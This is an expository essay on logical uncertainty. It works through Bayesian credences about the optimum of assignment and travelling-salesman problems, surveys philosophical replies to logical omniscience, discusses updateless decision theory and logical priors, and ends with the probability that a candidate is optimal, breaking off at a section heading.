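# Bayesian beliefs about the answer to an optimisation problem before it is computed

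## Uncertainty about an answer that is already fixed

An optimisation problem asks for the best option in a set, such as the cheapest way to staff a list of jobs or the shortest round trip through a list of cities. Once the numbers are set, the answer is fixed, because nothing random remains to happen. Yet a person who has only read the numbers usually cannot name the best option, and for some problems nobody may be able to name it for a very long time. This uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows is called *logical uncertainty*.

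Probability is the usual tool for handling uncertainty, but it is somewhat odd to use it when arithmetic alone would settle the answer. A certain route either is or is not the shortest, so giving it a 20% chance only reflects that one has not finished the calculation. Still, people make such estimates all the time, and often have to. A dispatcher must send the vans out before the computer has finished, and whether she should let it run for another hour depends on how likely she thinks a better route is to exist.

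### Three workers and three jobs

Suppose three workers are to do three jobs, one each, at these costs:

| | Job A | Job B | Job C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker 1 | 1 | 2 | 9 |
| Worker 2 | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Worker 3 | 7 | 5 | 4 |

An assignment can go down as three letters in the order of the workers, so that BAC sends worker 1 to job B, worker 2 to job A and worker 3 to job C. There are six:

| Assignment | Sum | Cost |
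|---|---|---|
| ABC | 1 + 6 + 4 | 11 |
| ACB | 1 + 8 + 5 | 14 |
| BAC | 2 + 2 + 4 | 8 |
| BCA | 2 + 8 + 7 | 17 |
| CAB | 9 + 2 + 5 | 16 |
| CBA | 9 + 6 + 7 | 22 |

BAC has the lowest total, 8, even though it leaves out the smallest entry in the table, the 1. Giving job A to worker 1 saves only 1 on that worker and leaves worker 2 with a job whose entry is 6 or 8. Following the obvious rule of thumb (take the smallest entry, cross out its row and column, and repeat) gives 1, then 4, then 6, for a total of 11.

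Suppose someone has seen the table of costs but has not added any of them up. If she has noticed only that there are six assignments, she might give each a probability of 1/6 of being optimal. If she has also noticed the cost of 1, she might favour the two assignments that use it, giving 1/4 each to ABC and ACB and 1/8 to each of the other four. That is a sensible guess, although the optimal assignment is in fact one of the other four.

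An *instance* is one fully specified optimisation problem, such as this table together with the rule of one job per worker. A *candidate* is a feasible solution, here one of the six assignments. The *cost function* assigns each candidate a cost, and the *optimum* is the candidate with the lowest cost. A *credence* is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. A credence of 1/6 in BAC can be read as a willingness to pay up to 1 for a ticket that returns 6 if BAC is the optimum.

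A *prior* is a credence held before some piece of evidence E comes in, and a *posterior* is the credence held after it. The *likelihood* is the probability of E on the assumption that a given hypothesis H is true. Bayes' rule connects them:

$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E)}$$

Metcalf (2022), in *Bayesianism*, states the rule as an instruction to make your new credence in H, on learning E, equal to your old credence in H given E. In his example, a playing card lies face down. The credence that it is an ace starts at 7.7% (four in 52), and other evidence later raises it to 9.5%.

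In the example of the three workers, the evidence can come from arithmetic alone. Suppose the woman with the table starts with a probability of 1/6 for each candidate, adds up ABC and BAC, and notes only that BAC has the lower total. This result is certain if BAC is the optimum and impossible if ABC is, so its likelihood is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. If the optimum is one of the other four, she has no reason to expect either ABC or BAC to have the lower total, so she sets the likelihood at 1/2. The overall probability of the result is then 1/6 + 4 × 1/12 = 1/2, and her posterior for BAC is 1/3. ABC drops to 0 and the other four stay at 1/6. A simple check confirms the 1/3, since the lower of two totals picked at random from six has two chances in six of being the lowest of all. With the lopsided prior, the same likelihoods would have given BAC and ACB a posterior of 2/7 each.

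In this calculation she used only the fact that BAC's total of 8 is less than 11. How low 8 is for a table like this should also affect how likely BAC is to be the best, but to use that information she would need a view about what the totals she hasn't worked out are likely to be. With only six candidates, she can do the remaining sums instead.

### From six candidates to 10³²

With 30 workers and 30 jobs there are about 2.7 × 10³² assignments, and a machine that checked a billion a second would need about eight million billion years to check them all. In the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip that visits every city on a list once, 30 cities allow about 4.4 × 10³⁰ different tours if the distance between two cities is the same in both directions.

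Equal credences are still easy to write down at this size, but they are nearly useless. Someone who checks a million million of the 30-worker assignments at random and keeps the cheapest has a credence of about 4 × 10⁻²¹ that it is the optimum. She has learned practically nothing, because a prior that treats every candidate alike does not account for the fact that assignments which share most of their entries have similar costs.

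However, a large number of candidates does not by itself make a problem hard. Assignment problems have a fast exact method, the Hungarian algorithm, which Harold Kuhn published in 1955. It uses the fact that subtracting a constant from every entry of a row or column lowers the total of every assignment by the same amount, so their ranking does not change. In the small table, subtracting 1, 2 and 4 from the three rows, and then 1 from column B, gives the rows (0, 0, 8), (0, 3, 6) and (3, 0, 0). No entry is negative and BAC's entries are all zero, so no assignment has a lower total, and there is no need to check the other five. BAC's original total is the sum of the amounts subtracted, 1 + 2 + 4 + 1 = 8. Larger tables usually need more rounds of subtraction. In modern versions, the work grows roughly with the cube of the number of workers, and a computer can solve a problem with 30 workers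 in well under a second.

No known method for the travelling salesman problem is guaranteed to run in time that grows only as a fixed power of the number of cities, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. A standard exact method, which builds up the best routes through ever larger subsets of the cities, takes on the order of 10¹² steps for 30 cities and 10³⁴ for 100. These figures hold for every instance. Specialised solvers often do far better, and have found provably optimal tours for particular instances of tens of thousands of cities, but they are not guaranteed to do so on a given instance. A person who has not yet run the Hungarian algorithm and a person facing a hard travelling salesman instance are uncertain in the same way, but the second needs far more computation to resolve the uncertainty.

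### Three kinds of ignorance

People fail to know an optimum for different reasons, and it is easy to run them together.

One kind of uncertainty is ignorance of the data. Suppose a coffee stain covers the cost of worker 2 on job A, and call the hidden number *a*. BAC now costs 6 + *a* and CAB costs 14 + *a*, while the other four totals are unchanged. The optimum is BAC if *a* is below 5 and ABC if it is above 5. Even someone who could do any amount of arithmetic instantly would have to ask worker 2 to find out which.

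Another source of uncertainty is ignorance of the cost function. Instead of a table of costs, one has a *black box* that takes an assignment and returns its total cost, which may come from a trial week at the factory or a long simulation. A common approach is to treat the unknown cost function as if it were random, with nearby inputs tending to have similar costs, and to guess the untried values from the tried ones. Jones, Schonlau and Welch described this approach in a paper on expensive black-box functions.

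Someone can also know both the data and the cost function but not the answer, like the woman with the clean table. Only this kind of ignorance is purely logical uncertainty. Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in California, give a simple example in the abstract that accompanies MIRI's *New report* (2015). The reasoner in their example knows a programming language and a program written in it, but doesn't know what the program outputs.

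The ideal agent of standard probability theory is never uncertain about an answer that its knowledge already fixes. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates this ideal with Alexei, who plays a video game and can hold the whole game in his head. He may be unsure which game he is playing, but he always knows what any given game would do when he presses a button. This idealisation is called *logical omniscience*, certainty about every logical consequence of what one knows. A logically omniscient reader of the workers' table would see the 8 immediately. The paper contrasts this ideal with an agent who is certain of the exact mathematical description of her universe but still uncertain about most of what follows from it.

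In practice, it can be hard to tell whether one lacks data or has yet to do a calculation. Suppose a factory quotes only totals, each known to be the sum of three entries from a hidden table. Each of the nine entries appears exactly once among ABC, BCA and CAB, and exactly once among ACB, BAC and CBA, so the two groups must have the same sum (44 in the example). Any five totals therefore determine the sixth. Someone who has five and hasn't noticed this may think she needs more data, when she could find the last total by subtraction.

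*Applications of logical uncertainty*, a blog post by someone who had worked on predicting protein structure, argues that experiments on protein folding resolve a logical uncertainty. The chain of atoms and the laws of physics together already imply how a protein folds, but the exact simulation would never finish, so researchers take X-ray or radio-wave readings of the molecule instead. The author hoped for a prior computed from the physics, which researchers could then update on the readings in the ordinary way.

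### Good's chess player and Savage's digit of pi

The British statistician I. J. Good (1950) gave an early example in *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence*. He considered the proposition that the millionth digit of pi is a 7. Nobody had calculated that far, and he thought it natural, "at any rate for betting purposes", to put the probability at about 1/10. His own axioms ruled this out, as did most other theories, because they assign probability 1 to every provable statement and 0 to every refutable one.

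Good's remedy was to loosen the axiom that equivalent propositions have equal probabilities, so that it applies only *if you have seen that* they are equivalent. Someone who has not yet worked out that "BAC is the optimum" follows from the table can then give it a credence of 1/6. Good noted that, under this version, a contradiction in someone's beliefs shows only that the beliefs are unreasonable now. They may have been reasonable the day before, when nobody had noticed the contradiction. He also thought the change was useful, since people who do applied mathematics or play chess often save time by assuming a result that seems very likely. For example, they assume that a convergent sequence has nearly reached its limit because the last three terms are close together. People use the same reasoning when they stop an optimisation run because it is no longer improving.

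In later work Good called a probability of this sort *dynamic* because it changes through thought alone. Chess is the clearest case, since the rules and the position fix whether White can force a win, and both players can see all the pieces. A player who thinks for ten minutes about a sacrifice may go from doubting that it works to being nearly sure, though no piece has moved. Good wanted to use such probabilities to guide a chess program's search.

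Seventeen years after Good's book, the American statistician Leonard Savage, whose axioms had become the standard foundation for personal probability, used pi to criticise his own theory. In *Difficulties in the theory of personal probability* (1967), he considered a person who has to bet on a remote digit of pi. To comply fully with the theory, this person would have to compute the digit, even if computing it cost more than the bet could win. This part of his objection also applies to the dispatcher and her vans, because a theory of rational choice that requires her always to find the optimum first does not account for the cost of finding it.

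The millionth digit of pi was computed in 1973 and is not a 7, but a later digit can always replace it as an example. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, uses digit number 10¹⁰⁰, which no one knows how to compute in a reasonable time, and observes that people still assign a probability of about 1/10 to each possible value. They can't derive this from a theorem, because no one has proved that the digits of pi occur equally often in the long run. For other questions, mathematics does provide a frequency. Before anyone has tried dividing a large number N by anything, its probability of being prime is about 1/ln N, or one in 69 for a number near 10³⁰. Learning from the last digit that the number is odd doubles this probability.

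In a comment on Yuan's article, the philosopher David Corfield applies Bayes' rule to an example. Someone has derived a formula for the curved surface area of a cone with its tip cut off, and is 50% sure of it. A friend points out that with the height set to zero, the formula gives the correct area of a flat ring. A correct formula would be certain to pass this test. If the joint probability that the formula is wrong and passes anyway is 0.1, the person's credence in it rises to 0.5/0.6, or about 83%. The area of the ring was never in doubt, so the person learned only the result of a calculation.

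A reader's comment under *Applications of logical uncertainty* links the subject to optimisation in general, describing every search problem in artificial intelligence as an instance of logical uncertainty and every search algorithm as a way of dealing with it. This is true of assignments, tours and schedules whose numbers are all given, but a search whose costs come from a week's trial at a factory also involves uncertainty from limited data. The post's author agreed with the comment but added that logical uncertainty need not be represented with probabilities. The Hungarian algorithm, for example, solves assignment problems without using any. The author thought probabilities would be useful if there were a principled way to turn background knowledge and completed computations into a distribution over the results of future computations.

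## Whether such beliefs can obey the laws of probability

The woman with the workers' table gave each of the six assignments a credence of 1/6, did two sums and updated by Bayes' rule. An old objection is that the laws of probability seem to rule out a credence of 1/6 in BAC, because anyone who knows the table and obeys those laws is already certain that BAC is the optimum.

### The objection from the axioms and from betting

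The argument has four premises:

1. A rational person's credences obey the axioms of probability.
2. Under the axioms, if A entails B, then B is at least as probable as A.
3. The table, together with the rule of one job per worker, entails that BAC is the optimum.
4. The woman is certain of the table and the rule.
5. So, if she is rational, she is certain that BAC is the optimum.

Six sums prove premise 3, and premise 4 only describes someone who has read the table. That leaves the two claims about probability. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) uses the 87,653rd digit of pi to illustrate how much these claims imply. If that digit is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, since in standard logic every statement implies every true statement. Someone who obeys the axioms must therefore be at least as sure that the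 digit is a 7 as she is that 1 + 1 = 2.

Some versions of the theory attach probabilities to sentences and give every logical truth a probability of 1. Others attach them to sets of possible worlds and give a probability of 1 to whatever holds in all of them. BAC gets a probability of 1 in both kinds of version, because no possible world contains this same table with a different optimum.

A second version of the objection uses bets. Garber, in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983), calls credences *coherent* if no series of bets in line with them would lose money in every possible state of the world. Suppose the woman had given each of the six assignments a probability of 1/4. She would then pay 1 for a ticket that returns 4 if ABC is the optimum, and 1 for a similar ticket on each of the other five. A bookie could sell her all six tickets for 6 and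 would pay out 4 on exactly one. She would lose 2 whichever assignment was best, so the bookie could profit without looking at the table.

Her actual credences of 1/6 add up to 1, so this trick fails. But if 1 is a fair price for a ticket that pays 6 when BAC is the optimum, she should be as willing to sell the ticket as to buy it. A bookie who has worked out that BAC is the optimum buys one for 1 and collects 6. The woman then loses 5 in every possible world that contains this table. Garrabrant and colleagues, who credit the point to the philosopher Ellery Eells, note that the bookie needs to know only one logical fact that the other person doesn't.

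If we accept the conclusion and treat certainty about the optimum as an ideal that nobody reaches, the theory gives poor advice to everyone who falls short of the ideal. *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (Elga and Rayo, 2021) describes a case in which Professor Moriarty gives John Watson a hard logic problem and will set off a bomb unless Watson answers correctly by noon. It is seconds before noon, and even experienced logicians would need hours, but Moriarty has accidentally left the answer on a note within easy reach. It is obviously rational for Watson to look at the note. Standard decision theory, as people usually apply it, treats him as certain of the answer from the start, so it implies that looking is irrational because it takes a little effort and gains him nothing. Savage made much the same complaint about the remote digit of pi.

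Still, we don't quite observe that people have middling credences in logical truths, because "credence" is a theoretical term, as Schwarz points out in *Logical omniscience*, a 2026 blog post. We observe people saying they don't know the 12th digit of pi, accusing a cashier of giving the wrong change when they themselves miscounted, or making a stupid move at chess. In the woman's case, we might observe that she wants the cheapest assignment and sends the workers out on ABC, at a cost of 11. A theory on which she was certain all along that BAC was the cheapest would have to explain her choice some other way.

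### Treating unfinished sums as open facts

Garber came to the problem through the history of science. In 1915 Einstein supported his new theory of gravity with an irregularity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had established more than half a century before. The philosopher Clark Glymour had objected that Bayes' rule can't account for this, because conditioning on something already certain changes no probabilities. Garber answered that Einstein's confidence rose when he discovered that the theory *entailed* the irregularity, and that this was a logical discovery. A Bayesian account of science must therefore allow for logical learning. Garber also found it absurd that, under the usual theory, it is irrational not to know the smallest prime above one million, but acceptable not to know how many volumes the Library of Congress holds.

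He allowed for uncertainty about entailment by giving up the single language in which a reasoner can express everything. His view, which he calls *local Bayesianism*, treats the theory as something like a pocket calculator, used for one problem at a time. The reasoner lists the sentences she cares about, including sentences of the form "A entails B", and treats each as a unit with no inner structure. A possible state of the world is any way of marking the listed sentences true or false. Some of these states mark "A entails B" as false, so a coherent reasoner can have any credence in it from 0 to 1.

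To make such a sentence behave somewhat like an entailment, Garber adds a condition, in which A ⊢ B stands for "A entails B":

$$P(A \wedge B \wedge (A \vdash B)) = P(A \wedge (A \vdash B))$$

In words, the person gives zero credence to a state in which A is true, A entails B, and B is false. He proved that credences can satisfy this condition and still lie strictly between 0 and 1 for every entailment sentence except those in which a tautology entails a contradiction, which get 0.

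He also gives an example in which one is already certain of the evidence and has credence 0.4 in a theory. One's credence that the theory entails the evidence is also 0.4, and one's credence that the theory is true and entails the evidence is 0.3. Learning of the entailment raises one's credence in the theory to 0.3/0.4, or 0.75.

The woman's update on ABC and BAC was of this kind. She gave "BAC has a lower total than ABC" a probability of 1/2, and conditioned on it after doing the sums. Garber compares this with a looser rule, under which a person who learns a logical fact raises its probability to 1 and then adjusts her other probabilities in any way that makes them all coherent. Under that rule, the 1/6 that ABC loses could go to BAC, to CBA, or to all five remaining candidates equally. Conditioning gives a single answer only because she had fixed the likelihoods before doing the sums.

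With this freedom, she has to supply most of the logic herself. Coherence over her list does not even require her to treat exactly one candidate as the optimum, unless she adds that as a condition. She could also give a credence of 1/6 to BAC being the optimum and 1/10 to "the table entails that BAC is the optimum". This satisfies Garber's condition, although anyone who sees that the table settles the question should make the two equal. If her list contains the six totals as separate sentences, she could know five of them and still give a credence of 1/2 to a total of 20 for CBA, even though subtraction would give her 22.

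The freedom also depends on how she writes the sentences down. Garber still expects the agent to be certain of every tautology in the chosen language, meaning every sentence that is true whichever of its parts are true. If she spelled out the arithmetic of the table using only "and", "or" and "not", the claim that no assignment costs less than 8 would be a tautology, and she would have to be certain of it again. Recognising tautologies can also be hard. The full truth table for 100 unanalysed sentences has about 10³⁰ rows.

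The logician Haim Gaifman proposed a related restriction for arithmetic in 2004. Roughly, his agent has credences over a limited set of sentences and must respect an implication only if the set contains a proof of it. A proof that BAC is the optimum might take six sums and five comparisons. If the woman's set lacks some of those steps and contains no other proof, she can keep her credence of 1/6. Once the set contains every step, she must be certain, even if she hasn't put the steps together. The set thus limits the size of the proofs her credences must respect, which is a fair way to describe someone with limited resources, but someone still has to choose the set.

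### Coherence as far as one has reasoned

Hacking (2012), in *Slightly more realistic personal probability*, first published in 1967, ties coherence to what a person actually knows. A state of affairs counts as possible for her unless she knows that it is not the case. She can know some premises, and a rule that leads from them to a conclusion, without knowing the conclusion, because she may never have put them together.

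This distinguishes the two bookies. The bookie who sells six tickets for 6 exposes a real fault, because the woman can see from her own prices that she will lose 2 in every case she considers possible. The bookie who buys the BAC ticket has only done more arithmetic than she has. As far as she knows, CAB might be the optimum, in which case she would keep the 1. Once she has added up all six totals, the same sale would be a mistake.

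It is tempting to ask for a little more than this. Most people would call it irrational to be more confident that it is sunny and windy than that it is sunny, even in someone who had never compared the two. So perhaps a rational person's credences should respect all the *obvious* entailments, and only those. Elga and Rayo show that no single set of credences can do this. Suppose A₁ obviously entails A₂, A₂ obviously entails A₃, and so on up to Aₙ. Write q for the person's credences. Respecting each step means that

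$$q(A_1) \le q(A_2) \le \dots \le q(A_n)$$

and therefore q(A₁) ≤ q(Aₙ), however far from obvious the entailment from A₁ to Aₙ may be.

The workers' table gives a short chain of this kind. The table entails the table plus "ABC costs 11", which entails both of these plus "ACB costs 14", and so on for a few more steps until "BAC is the optimum". Each step is easy to check. If the woman is certain of the table and respects every step, her credence that BAC is the optimum is 1. The same goes for a travelling salesman instance with 30 cities, where listing all the tours and comparing their lengths is also a chain of obvious steps, though it has more than 10³⁰ of them.

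Hacking's version avoids the problem because it covers only the steps a person has taken. But then somebody who never thinks about the table can hardly break the rules. She could put 9/10 on CBA, the most expensive assignment, and be as coherent as the woman with her six equal credences. Garrabrant and colleagues raise this difficulty for all proposals that relax the rule about entailments until someone has proved the entailment. Such proposals leave open what the probabilities should be before the proof, which is when an optimiser would use them. Garrabrant and colleagues instead keep a weaker betting test, which counts only betting strategies that a reasonably fast program could carry out.

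### Measuring the incoherence

In *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)*, the statisticians Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2019) keep the strict standard but measure how far people fall short of it. They read Savage's example of the digit of pi as a challenge to represent uncertainty in a way that lets a person learn from thinking or computing alone. They suggest using the *rate of incoherence*, a measure they had developed twenty years earlier. It is roughly the loss that a bookie can guarantee to impose on the person, divided by the size of the bets.

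A simple version of the rate divides the guaranteed loss by what the ticket pays. In the table's example, this rate falls as the woman does more of the calculation. At a credence of 1/6, she sells a BAC ticket for 1 and has to pay 6, so the rate is 5/6. After adding up ABC and BAC, she has a credence of 1/3 and charges 2 for the same ticket, so the rate is 2/3. When she has all six totals, the rate is 0.

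The rate need not fall steadily, however. Suppose she leaves BAC until last. After five sums, ABC has the lowest total so far, and by her earlier reasoning she should give it a probability of 5/6 and BAC 1/6. She has now settled 10 of the 15 pairwise comparisons, but a bookie who knows the answer can still take 5/6 of a BAC ticket from her, the same as before she started.

A more practical difficulty is that the woman can work out her rate only if she knows which assignment is the optimum, and then she no longer needs it. She needs only her prices to find faults like the six tickets that cost 6 and return 4. Someone who already has the answers can still use the measure, for example to grade a forecasting method on small instances, but it does not give the woman a prior for a large one.

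### Separate beliefs for separate tasks

Elga and Rayo drop the original argument's unstated assumption that a person has one set of credences for all purposes. They imagine two people working on a crossword clue that asks for an English word ending in MT. Both can spell "dreamt" and would say yes if asked whether it ends in MT, but only one of them solves the clue. On Elga and Rayo's account, both have the information, but the second person can't access it for the purpose of solving that clue.

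They therefore describe a person by an *access table*, which pairs each kind of situation with a coherent set of credences. The woman's might look like this:

| Situation | Credence that BAC is the optimum |
|---|---|
| Asked for the cheapest assignment, no totals in mind | 1/6 |
| Has the totals of ABC and BAC in mind | 1/3 |
| Has all six totals in mind | 1 |

In each situation, the person should choose the option with the highest expected utility according to the credences in that situation's row. If there is only one row, this is the standard rule. Elga and Rayo apply their requirement of logical competence to the whole table, so new batches of obvious information become available as the person's attention moves. This avoids the trouble with long chains, because no single row has to respect every obvious step. The same rule applies to choosing what to think about next. In his present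 row, Watson has little idea of the solution, but a glance at the note would move him to a row that contains it, so he should look.

This is quite a natural description of people who calculate, but it is harder to say which rows belong in the table. Elga and Rayo accept that the rows have to be fine enough to capture how the person behaves and coarse enough to explain it. If every slight change of situation had its own row, the table would be little more than a list of things she is disposed to do.

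Arithmetic also fits the scheme less well than spelling does. Each row's credences range over possible worlds, and "dreamt" is not an English word in some of those worlds, but 2 + 2 + 4 is 8 in all of them. One response, adopted by the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, is that the woman is ignorant of something about language, such as whether the sentence "BAC is the cheapest" expresses a truth. Critics find this an odd account of someone who speaks the language perfectly well but hasn't added up the numbers.

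### How a sum can be informative

On all of these replies, the woman can learn something by adding up numbers that were in front of her from the start. Information theory may seem to rule this out. In Claude Shannon's theory, a message is informative to the extent that the receiver could not have predicted it. If X is the table and f(X) is anything a program computes from it, the uncertainty left in f(X) once X is known is zero:

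$$H(f(X) \mid X) = 0$$

Computing can rearrange the data, or throw some of it away, but it can't add to it.

*On the Mechanical Creation of Mathematical Concepts* (Asvin G., 2026) explains how a deterministic calculation can provide information. When a mathematician checks a special case of a conjecture, the result has no uncertainty in Shannon's sense, but she is unsure whether the conjecture is true. The information she gains is the amount by which the result shifts her belief in the conjecture. A calculation that raises her confidence in the conjecture from 50% to 95% therefore gives her a lot of information.

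One can put numbers on this with *relative entropy*, a standard measure of the change from old credences pᵢ to new credences qᵢ:

$$\sum_i q_i \log_2 \frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

Moving from 50% to 95% is a gain of about 0.71 bits. The woman's first update, which doubled her credence in BAC, gained her exactly 1/3 of a bit. Going from her starting beliefs to certainty in BAC takes about 2.58 bits. The measure counts movement towards wrong answers as well as right ones. If she leaves BAC until last and reaches a credence of 5/6 in ABC, she has gained about 1.93 bits but is more wrong about ABC than when she began.

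Some computations give far more information than others for the same effort. Asvin G. uses the example of whether dominoes can cover the 62 squares left on a chessboard after two diagonally opposite corners are removed. Each failed attempt gives almost no information about whether another would work. But a domino always covers one square of each colour, and the missing corners have the same colour. This leaves 30 squares of one colour and 32 of the other, so dominoes cannot cover the board. The subtractions of the Hungarian algorithm are similarly informative in assignment problems, since they prove one assignment optimal without anyone adding up the others.

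This is a problem for anyone who wants to handle all logical learning by conditioning. Before anyone thinks of colouring the board, nobody has a credence in the sentence "the colours are unequal in number", so nobody has a likelihood for it. Asvin G. proposes that mathematicians keep a network of confidences in related statements and update it after each calculation, and mentions the mathematician Timothy Gowers's suggestion that the updating is broadly Bayesian. The exact mechanism is an open question, and a new concept changes the network itself.

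### A bet on a logical coin

Suppose these problems can be solved and an agent can update on the results of its computations just as it updates on observations. There is an argument that the agent would come to regret being built that way.

The argument starts from a thought experiment called *counterfactual mugging*. A very reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for 100. If it lands heads, the predictor pays the agent 10,000, but only if the agent would have handed over the 100 on tails. Before the toss, being an agent that pays has an expected value of ½ × 10,000 − ½ × 100 = 4,950. After the coin lands tails, paying just loses 100. An agent that updates on what it sees will therefore refuse, so if it hears of the game beforehand, it will want to bind itself to pay.

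The coin can be replaced with a mathematical question that the agent has not worked out, such as whether a remote digit of pi is even or whether the shortest tour in some 100-city instance has an even length. If the agent's credence is 1/2, the calculation is the same, and the agent again wants to commit to paying. Later it computes the answer, finds that the length is even, and is asked for 100. An agent that has updated on the computation refuses, against its own earlier wishes.

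The argument for paying is that the agent should be consistent. If it ought to pay when a coin has landed tails, because it would have wanted this policy beforehand, the same reasoning seems to apply when the result came from a calculation. But the logical version is stranger because, unlike the result of a coin toss, whether a tour's length is even or odd could not have come out differently. In the small table, the agent would have to keep making sacrifices for the sake of a case in which 2 + 2 + 4 is not 8, even after doing the sum. Many people who are willing to pay after the coin toss will be reluctant to do this.

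Ordinary optimisation rarely raises the problem. The cost of the dispatcher's vans on a given route doesn't depend on what she would have done if the calculation had given a different result, so before the computer runs she is happy to let her later self act on its results. The conflict arises when someone rewards or punishes her for what she would do in a case that turns out to be impossible.

### The search for a fixed logical prior

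With the ordinary coin, an agent can avoid regret by choosing a policy once, using a fixed prior over possible worlds. The policy specifies what to do for each observation, so observations change the agent's actions but not the beliefs it used to choose the policy. Decision theorists call such an agent *updateless*. The obvious way to extend this to mathematics is to give the agent a fixed "logical prior" over the results of computations.

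Benson-Tilsen explains why this is difficult in *Open problem*, a post that was online by March 2017. An agent's credences determine how it trades off one possible world against another, so changing its credences is rather like changing its goals. Before the agent learns a logical fact, it gives some weight to worlds where the fact is false. Afterwards it gives them none, so its earlier and later selves want different things. A fixed prior would prevent this, but it has to be easy enough to compute and still contain enough information to be useful.

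These two requirements are in tension. The prior should not include new logical facts merely because the agent spends longer computing it, since each added fact brings back the conflict. But it must also reflect what the available policies would lead to. The consequences of the policy "run the solver for an hour, then send the vans out on the best route it has found", for example, depend on what the solver would output, which is itself a logical fact. The agent must also be able to benefit from later computations, or it would do no better than someone who never ran the solver.

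Existing methods did not meet these demands at the time of the post. A logical inductor, a program that prices mathematical statements by simulating traders who bet on them, learns from computation, but the learning happens inside the traders. Early on, it assigns a probability of about 1/2 to a remote binary digit of pi being 1. Much later, it assigns a probability close to 0 or 1, although nobody has explicitly conditioned it on the digit. Benson-Tilsen notes that there is then no sensible way to recover the probabilities it would have assigned if the computation had come out the other way, which an updateless agent needs.

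Another option is for an agent to compute a small, finite state of belief once and use it to decide everything that follows, including which computations to run. Such an agent is stable in a rather trivial sense, because it never consults any other beliefs. But an outsider can say little about how it will behave, except that it will do whatever seemed best when it computed those beliefs.

In ordinary probability theory, someone who wants to assume nothing beyond the given information can often use the distribution of *maximum entropy*, the most spread-out one that fits that information. Benson-Tilsen would like a counterpart for logic, a state of belief that includes the computations already done and adds no further logical information. Building in a few facts at the start would do no harm, because the agent would never have been uncertain about them. But what would have been true if a computation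 had come out differently may depend partly on human judgement. If so, mathematics alone could not pick out the right prior.

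## The probability that a candidate is the best one

After adding up two of the six totals, the woman with the workers' table had a credence of 1/3 in BAC. She can improve on this by considering how low BAC's total of 8 is. The nine entries average almost 5, so she might expect each remaining total to be about 15, with a standard deviation of about 4. If she treats the four totals as independent draws from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with that mean and standard deviation, each has a chance of about 0.96 of exceeding 8. The chance that all four do is 0.96⁴, or about 0.85, which is her new credence in BAC.

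She now derives her beliefs about the optimum from a distribution over costs, rather than assigning credences to the candidates directly. The calculation is the same whether the costs have yet to be worked out or come from a black box. Most of the methods below come from work on black boxes, where the candidates are usually points in a continuous space, such as the settings of a machine. Finding a sensible distribution for assignments or tours is a separate problem.

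### From costs to the optimum

Suppose there are n candidates, x₁ to xₙ, and f(xᵢ) is the cost of xᵢ. Given a probability distribution p(f) over cost functions, the *belief about the optimum*, written p_min, is

$$p_{\min}(x_i) = P\big(f(x_i) \le f(x_j)\ \text{for all } j \ne i\big) = \int p(f)\prod_{j\ne i}\theta\big[f(x_j)-f(x_i)\big]\,df$$

Here θ is 1 if the number in brackets is zero or more, and 0 if it is negative. The product is therefore 1 for a cost function on which no candidate has a lower value than xᵢ, and 0 for any other. If ties have probability zero, the n values of p_min add up to 1. A simple way to estimate them is to draw many cost functions from p(f) and find the fraction on which each candidate has the lowest value.

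Hennig and Schuler (2012), in *Entropy Search for Information-Efficient Global Optimization*, define the same quantity for a bounded continuous region I:

$$p_{\min}(x) = \int p(f)\prod_{\tilde x\in I,\ \tilde x\ne x}\theta\big[f(\tilde x)-f(x)\big]\,df$$

A continuous region contains infinitely many other candidates besides x, so the product has infinitely many factors. They define it by applying the finite formula to a finite set of points spread over the region, then making the points denser. In the limit, p_min is a density, which gives probabilities to areas and usually zero probability to any single point. They leave open exactly which distributions this limit exists for. They consider this a minor issue in practice, because anyone who knows that the true function is continuous and bounded should use a distribution that reflects this.

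### A likely winner can be a bad choice

Suppose candidate A is certain to cost 10, while candidate B costs 8 with probability 0.6 and 20 with probability 0.4. B is better with probability 0.6, so p_min is 0.6 for B and 0.4 for A. But B's expected cost is 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 20 = 12.8, so someone who has to choose now and wants the lowest expected cost should pick A.

Two other quantities are easy to confuse with p_min. Both compare a candidate with a fixed benchmark η, usually the lowest cost found so far. The *probability of improvement* is the chance that the candidate costs less than η. The *expected improvement* is the average amount by which it undercuts η, counting zero when it doesn't. If the belief about f(x) is normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ, they are

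$$\mathrm{PI}(x) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\eta-\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

$$\mathrm{EI}(x) = E\big[\max(0,\ \eta-f(x))\big] = (\eta-\mu)\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\eta-\mu}{\sigma}\right)+\sigma\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{\eta-\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ(z) is the probability of a value below z. With η set at A's cost of 10, B has a probability of improvement of 0.6 and an expected improvement of 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. Expected improvement thus gives a reason to find out what B costs (it is one way of putting a value on a computation), even though B is the wrong choice if nobody can check.

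With two candidates, B's probability of improvement equals its p_min. A third candidate separates them. Let C cost 9 with probability 0.9 and 11 with probability 0.1, independently of B:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 10 | 12.8 | 9.2 |
| p_min | 0.04 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Probability of improvement on 10 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Expected improvement on 10 | 0 | 1.2 | 0.9 |

C has the lowest expected cost and is the most likely to cost less than 10. But B is the most likely to be the best of the three, because C can be the best only when B costs 20.

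The p_min row also depends on how the costs vary together. If C costs 11 only when B costs 8, then A can never be the best, and C's p_min rises to 0.4. The other rows don't change, because each entry in them depends on only one candidate's costs.

### What a mistake costs

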